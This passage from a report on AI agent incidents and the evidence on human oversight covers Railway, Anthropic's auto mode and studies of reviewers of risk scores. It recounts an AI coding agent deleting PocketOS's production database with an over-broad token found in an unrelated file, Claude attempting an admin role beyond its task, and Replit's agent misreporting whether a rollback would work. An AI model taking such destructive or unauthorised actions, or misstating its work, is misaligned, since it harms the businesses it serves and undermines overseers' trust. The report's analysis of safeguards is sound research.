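In the one incident that Amazon connects with AI, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Restricting the tool's permissions wouldn't have helped, because a person took the action. A senior engineer's approval would have helped only if that engineer had known the wiki was outdated or had checked it. Amazon also said its systems had let the mistake have a broader impact than it should have. Limiting how much of the site one change can affect would reduce the damage, whether a person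 or an AI tool was at fault.

### PocketOS: nine seconds, and a token that could do too much

The deletion of PocketOS's database on 24 April 2026 is better documented than either earlier case, because both PocketOS and its hosting company, Railway, published detailed accounts. PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. According to Crane's post, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test version of the system, when it ran into a problem with credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway.

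The agent used a token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete production data. The volume held the live database, and Railway deleted it without asking for confirmation. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. The backups appeared to be gone too, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings.

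Railway later recovered the data. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's account for Railway, accepts much of the criticism. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but when a program sent the same command directly, the volume was deleted immediately. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both routes and also delays the deletion of backups.

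Crane says that every Railway token had unlimited power, but Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed, including tokens for a single project. He concedes that the choice wasn't obvious when creating a token and that the easiest route gave too much access. A project token would have protected PocketOS only if the project didn't contain the live database or the token was limited to staging.

Crane also published the agent's explanation, which listed the safety rules it had broken. The explanation shows that the model had access to the rules when it wrote the list, but it is poor evidence of why the deletion happened. The model produced it afterwards, in response to a question, and Replit's agent had been wrong even about whether a rollback would work.

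Crane wanted Railway to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as a text message to the owner. That could have prevented the interruption, if the owner read the message carefully. Railway's two-day delay lets the interruption happen but keeps the data. It also lets people decide with better evidence, since a company whose bookings have vanished knows that something is wrong. Two days is plenty of time to notice that a live database is gone, but it may be too short for an archive that nobody opens for months.

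### Which responses depend on someone's attention

| Response | Type | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate databases (Replit) | Hard limit | The agent obtains production credentials |
| Planning-only mode (Replit) | Hard limit while switched on | The user leaves it off, or the software fails to enforce it |
| Easier restoration (Replit) | Neither, because the agent keeps its authority | The harm is of a kind that no backup can reverse |
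| Peer review for production access (Amazon) | Supervision requirement | The colleague approves out of habit |
| Senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes (reported, denied by Amazon) | Supervision requirement | Senior engineers run out of time |
| 48-hour delay on deletion (Railway) | Hard limit on permanent loss | Nobody notices within two days |
| Narrower tokens (Railway) | Hard limit | The customer picks a broad one |

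Hard limits would have prevented permanent loss in the Replit and PocketOS cases, and the companies could have set them without knowing why the agent behaved as it did. Boeing, by contrast, had to understand the 737 MAX's MCAS in detail to restrict it safely. But many companies had still not applied such limits. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes another agent with access to a production server.

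### What a 97% approval rate means

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of these requests. The figure had risen to 97% by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve requests without reading them.

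The approval rate alone can't show whether reviewers are careful. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 5 are dangerous and 25 are harmless but unwanted. A careful reviewer rejects those 30 and approves the other 97%. A reviewer who rejects 30 requests at random has the same approval rate, but will most likely approve all five dangerous ones. If nearly everything an agent proposes is fine, good review should produce a high approval rate.

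Other evidence supports Anthropic's suspicion. The company reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, but 3% of its requests to run individual commands. People are evidently willing to refuse when they have something substantial to judge, although they may also disagree with a plan over taste or method, which doesn't happen with a single command. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend planting errors, which is a more direct test. In Anthropic's own trial, paid testers caught only about one in seven planted dangerous commands.

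Many users also stop approving requests one by one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often than new users, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That may work when a task goes wrong slowly, but the PocketOS failure took nine seconds, which was too fast for anyone to step in.

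### A reviewer's time

Some of this clicking happens because developers get more requests than they have time to review. In the invented example below, a developer has one hour a day to review an agent's requests. The last two columns assume that the developer sees only irreversible actions, and that these make up 0.8% of the total. Anthropic estimated that share by having Claude classify nearly a million actions by many kinds of agents.

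| Requests per day | Time for each if the developer reviews all | Irreversible requests | Time for each if the developer reviews only these |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 14 seconds | 2 | 30 minutes |
| 1,000 | 3.6 seconds | 8 | 7.5 minutes |
| 5,000 | 0.7 seconds | 40 | 1.5 minutes |

A developer who spent 30 seconds on each of 1,000 approval requests would need more than eight hours. With 5,000 requests, there isn't time to read them. A company that responds to an incident by requiring approval for every action may therefore end up with less scrutiny of the dangerous ones.

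### Choosing what to confirm

The table strongly supports asking for fewer confirmations. A person who sees eight requests a day can find out what each would delete and whether a backup exists. Railway already lets users group changes and review the differences before anything takes effect, so one decision covers a whole batch. This resembles Kasneci and Kasneci's proposal to require more human confirmation as the risk rises.

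In Anthropic's auto mode, a second model checks each action that the fixed rules haven't allowed and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond what the user asked for. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude had to set up read-only access to billing data and tried to use a role with full administrative control. The check stopped it. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans in August 2026.

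Auto mode increases automated authority, the opposite of a partial rollback. The argument for it is that the manual approval it replaces was a weak check. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without interruption.

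In an earlier test, the automated check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user intended. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who had asked Claude to "clean up" some work had not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

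The best reason to keep some manual approvals is that the checking model has to guess what the user meant. Anthropic itself wrote that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who actually examine every action, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Approving a plan does not replace that review. The PocketOS agent deleted the volume in response to a problem that came up during the work, and a plan written beforehand would probably not have mentioned the deletion.

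Requiring confirmation only for actions labelled irreversible is also risky. An agent can do serious damage through a series of steps that each look minor, and a label can be wrong, as when the PocketOS agent treated a production volume as part of staging. A company can cover some of these cases by restricting permissions first, then asking people to confirm any dangerous actions that are still possible. At PocketOS, nobody would have needed to reject the deletion if the token for managing web addresses had been limited to that task.

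## Experiments on human oversight: does it correct errors, and does it win acceptance?

Companies and agencies often add a human reviewer without measuring how many mistakes that person catches. Experimenters can measure this because they know how each case turned out or which of the machine's recommendations were wrong. Other experiments measure how people's beliefs about who made a decision affect how fair or legitimate it seems to them. A review process can catch few mistakes and still make decisions seem fair or legitimate.

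### Risk scores and the people who use them

Many American courts use risk scores to estimate how likely a defendant released before trial is to be rearrested or miss a court date. Judges make the release decision, and courts count on them to disregard a bad score. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) tested how well 554 people recruited online could do this. Each participant estimated the risk for 25 real defendants whose outcomes the researchers knew, and about half also saw a statistical model's prediction.

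Each estimate earned 1 minus the square of its error. Someone who put the risk at 30% earned 0.91 if the defendant complied with the terms of release and 0.51 if not. People without the model averaged 0.756, people who saw its prediction averaged 0.786, and the model alone averaged 0.807. Seeing the model's predictions therefore improved people's estimates, but the changes people made to those predictions made them less accurate on average. More confident participants tended to do worse, and participants' opinions of the model's accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had been on their cases.

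Participants also raised the estimate above the model's for 30% of black defendants, compared with 22% of white defendants. Green and Chen traced this gap to features such as prior convictions, which the model had already accounted for and which were more common among the black defendants.

*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* reports a larger experiment by the same researchers, which compared several ways of presenting the model. It had 1,156 participants for pretrial release and 732 for loans.

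| What participants saw | Average score, pretrial release | Average score, loans |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| The model's prediction | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| The model's prediction, after making their own | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| The model's prediction, then the outcome of each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Model alone, for comparison | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Participants were most accurate when they made their own judgment before seeing the model's prediction, but the advantage over simply seeing the prediction was only 0.03 to 0.05 standard deviations. Judging first improved fairness more. When participants simply saw the prediction, their changes to it added 2.3 percentage points of estimated risk for black defendants relative to white ones, and judging first cut this to 0.6 points. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) found no sign that lay participants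 anchored on a model's prediction, which may be why asking for their own answer first improved accuracy so little.

Feedback made people less accurate. A defendant either is rearrested or isn't, so participants who saw the outcomes started guessing close to 0% or 100%. Someone who rightly puts a risk at 30% will appear wrong whatever happens. Kasneci and Kasneci's proposal would make it possible to tell reviewers that they have just approved a planted error. That feedback is much clearer, and this experiment isn't evidence against it.

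None of the arrangements reliably led people to rely less on the model's worse predictions. That was a hard test, though. If a defendant with a 20% risk is rearrested, the prediction looks poor afterwards, even though the file may have contained no warning. A fairer test of oversight would use faults that a reviewer could in principle notice.

### Professionals who had been warned

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested human oversight with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues reported the experiment in 2024 in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. Some worked alone, and others saw grades from one of two AI models. The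 "fair" model ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" model used both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat less strongly. The researchers told people using the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one. Those working alone favoured women. Those using the fair model showed no preference between men and women, while those using the discriminatory model favoured men. The discriminatory model also made the professionals less likely to choose Italians.

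These reviewers often overruled the models. Even when a model graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But they overruled the models partly to suit their own preferences, so the overrides didn't remove the discrimination. A high override rate is therefore no better evidence of careful oversight than the high approval rates for coding agents.

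The way the researchers paid participants makes the result harder to interpret. Professionals earned more if the applicants they chose performed well, and the discriminatory model was more accurate than the other one, at 92% against 85% in the banking version. Correcting for discrimination could therefore cost them money. Many real employers create the same conflict, and in follow-up interviews participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. But the experiment doesn't show how well the same people would have done if they had been assigned to find discrimination and paid according to their success.

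Participants also asked for guidance on when to override. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving reviewers this guidance, along with data on their own performance and possible biases.

### When reviewers do catch mistakes

Some reviewers are much better at catching software errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a child-welfare hotline in the United States, where staff decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault had made the software show wrong risk scores for some families. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

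*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) is about cases in which a court rules for the plaintiff because the defendant hasn't responded. Somebody still has to check that the plaintiff has met each legal requirement. An AI assistant did this better than unaided people on every requirement. People who used the assistant accepted some of its mistakes but caught most of them, and on most requirements they did better than the assistant alone.

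A likely reason for the difference is that these reviewers had information they could check the machine's output against. Hotline staff had the details of the report, and the people checking default judgments had the court papers. The participants in Green and Chen's experiments had only a short profile, most of which the model had already used, and were predicting what would happen after the defendant's release.

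Reviewers may still struggle with the cases where their help matters most. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, the kind a company would likely pass to a person. The model was wrong on 76 of them. Showing people the model's two leading answers made them much more accurate when the model was right, but did not meaningfully help when it was wrong. The researchers also tried splitting each question into smaller tasks and hiding the model's answers. This seems to have prevented over-reliance, but people then did only about as well as they had without help.

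### How a good machine can make review harmful

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2024 review of more than 100 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues. On average, a person and an AI system working together did worse than the better of the two did alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks. Combining the two tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better.

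For example, suppose a reviewer catches 60% of a machine's wrong decisions but also overturns 5% of its correct ones.

| Machine's errors in 1,000 decisions | Errors the reviewer corrects | Correct decisions the reviewer overturns | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 40 | 120 |
| 20 | 12 | 49 | 57 |

The same reviewer removes 80 errors from the poor machine's output and adds 37 to the good one's. With these invented rates, review reduces errors only if the machine makes more than about 77 in 1,000.

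The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, and often they aren't. If a missed error deletes a company's database and a mistaken override wastes ten minutes, the reviewer is well worth having even for the good machine. For a parole decision, the two kinds of error are harder to rank, since one may harm a future victim and the other keeps someone in prison needlessly.

### What improves review

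In 2021 Zana Buçinca and two colleagues tested ways of making people think before they accept an AI's advice. Their 199 participants had to give their own answer first, wait for the recommendation, or ask to see it. These measures reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. An organisation that chooses its review software by user ratings may therefore pick one of the least effective versions.

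Explanations do not reliably improve human oversight. In Green and Chen's larger experiment, listing the factors behind each prediction did not make people more accurate. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, in The Parliament Magazine, describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

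Explanations aimed at a specific fault may do better. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations about fairness led to fairer parole decisions. The researchers invented both the recommendations and the explanations so that they could control the bias, so they knew exactly what to explain. The developers of a real system may not know that it is biased.

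Reviewers also need to know what their job is. In the workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), most people asked to oversee an AI that marked students' tests began by marking all the tests themselves. This gives an independent check but saves no labour and would be impractical for thousands of tests. Participants then suggested focusing on unusual answers, tests with zero or full marks, and cases where a few missing points would make a student fail. Choosing such targets requires some knowledge of how the system tends to go wrong, which new reviewers usually lack.

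### Who people think made the decision

Experiments on acceptance usually present the same decision to everyone and vary only the description of who made it. In 2018 Min Kyung Lee asked people to judge decisions by a manager or an algorithm. They considered the two equally fair for mechanical tasks such as scheduling, but considered the algorithm less fair for tasks that seemed to need human judgement, such as hiring.

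In a 2020 experiment with 572 people in Germany, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich compared political decisions in the European Union made by politicians alone, by an AI system alone, and by politicians with an AI system's help. Participants tended to regard decisions by the AI system alone as illegitimate. They rated the process and its results about as highly when politicians had an AI system's help as when politicians decided alone, although they still thought it more democratic for politicians to decide alone.

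In a 2022 study, Ari Waldman and Kirsten Martin varied the type of public decision, the data behind it, the errors it was likely to produce and the safeguards around it. Having a human in the loop made an algorithm's decisions seem more legitimate even when they were likely to contain significant errors. This effect was greatest for important decisions such as parole, policing and healthcare, where the errors a reviewer misses do the most harm.

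Acceptance also seems to depend only loosely on how much control people have. In 2018 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published experiments in which people chose between an imperfect algorithm's forecasts and their own. Many more chose the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and they were about as willing to use it when they could make only slight adjustments as when they could make larger ones.

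But those participants were using the algorithm, and someone who loses a benefit because of an algorithm's decision may be more demanding. In a direct test, researchers would tell some people that the reviewer has the time and authority to reverse the result, and others that the reviewer approves hundreds of cases an hour and almost never changes one. None of these experiments included that comparison.

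But people also care about what a decision is based on. In a separate study of decisions by companies, Martin and Waldman found that notices and impact assessments generally did not make algorithmic decisions seem more legitimate. A right to appeal did so for people with bad outcomes, but most of this benefit disappeared if the decision rested on an arbitrary or morally dubious factor, such as the day of the week or race. A safeguard can thus stop reassuring people once they know that the rule behind a decision is bad. In the Robodebt case, the government had hidden legal advice that would have shown people the rule was bad.

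### Ben Green's argument, and "humanwashing"

Ben Green, who co-authored the risk-score experiments, used this kind of evidence to make a broader argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Green surveyed 41 policies that require or encourage human oversight and found two flaws. First, people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies call for. Second, as a result, the policies make faulty algorithms look safe to adopt and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm.

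One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a commercial risk score, at sentencing. The court required a notice about the score's limitations and told judges to use discretion. It therefore relied on judges to recognise when a score was wrong, which Green and Chen's participants could not do.

Wilson and colleagues restate the argument under the name "humanwashing", which they compare to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. They object to the phrase "human in the loop" because it doesn't specify what the person sees, when they can intervene or whether intervening changes anything. They also point to a legal incentive to add a nominal reviewer. Some protections in the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so adding a reviewer could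 take a system outside them. The paper contains no new experiment, and its main contribution is a demand that anyone who mentions a human in the loop show evidence of what that person achieves.

The evidence supports Green's claim about legitimacy fairly well. Waldman and Martin found the effect he describes among members of the public, and the Ombudsman's report on Robodebt had the same effect on ministers and journalists. Policymakers appear to share the intuition. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as the default safeguard in American proposals for AI in government and calls its logic "politically reassuring".

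The hotline staff and the people checking default judgments corrected real mistakes, so the claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too broad. Green's proposal would let an agency use human oversight if it first produced evidence that the oversight works and then won public approval for the system. The Parliament Magazine's article similarly accepts that oversight sometimes works, and says the EU's AI Act should require tests of whether it does. The two differ mainly over what should happen by default, because Green would make the agency justify using an algorithm at all.

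Another reply is that a human reviewer gives people someone to appeal to. *Better together*, an article on European AI governance, notes that the EU's Court of Justice has linked human intervention to fairness in rulings on airline passenger data and credit scoring. In the credit-scoring case, about the German company Schufa, the court held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. This narrows the loophole that worries Wilson and colleagues, because involving a bank employee who routinely follows the score doesn't necessarily exempt the decision from the rules on automated decisions.

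An appeal can correct errors that routine review misses because the person appealing brings new information and has a strong reason to find the mistake. But it helps only people who know about the decision and have the time to contest it. Robodebt also shows that an agency can lose appeals one at a time and keep applying the same rule to everyone else. An appeal body that can require the agency to change the rule, or at least publishes its decisions, protects people better than one that can only correct single cases.

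### From the laboratory to pilots, drivers and officials

Most of these experiments used people with little at stake. In the 2021 study of anchoring, participants spent less than ten seconds on most cases. Judges and pilots are trained, and they have a reputation and sometimes their own life to protect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that over-reliance on automation varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, so an error rate from an online experiment shouldn't be applied directly to a courtroom or a cockpit.

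For drivers and pilots, the experiments probably make oversight look easier than it is. Participants receive one case at a time and know that each needs an answer, whereas a driver using Autopilot has to notice unprompted that the system has gone wrong, perhaps after months without trouble. The insurers' study of Tesla drivers is a better guide to that problem than any experiment with risk scores. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people using automated systems in aviation have both overlooked problems that the system failed to flag and acted on its incorrect advice. Asking for an independent judgement first is also impractical when a Patriot crew has a minute to decide.

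The results apply best to officials who decide one file at a time, and some evidence on these officials comes from real courts. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports preliminary results from a field experiment in which a judge received a risk score in only some cases. The score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes a trial in which judges followed an algorithm's recommendations 70% of the time but made about as many errors as judges without them. Several other studies in the review found that judges often overrode the algorithm, and in one of them a subset of judges did better than the algorithm.

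Real judges therefore seem more willing to disagree with an algorithm than Green's argument might suggest, though on average their disagreement has not made them clearly more accurate. If a court could identify the judges who do better than the algorithm and find out what they notice, it would learn more about effective oversight than it would from the average result.

Accuracy is also only part of an official's job. A judge deciding on release has to weigh the defendant's liberty as well as the risk. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, found that showing lay people a risk score improved their predictions but also made them give risk more weight in their decisions. A reviewer who corrected every mistaken score could therefore still detain people they would have released if they hadn't seen a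 score.
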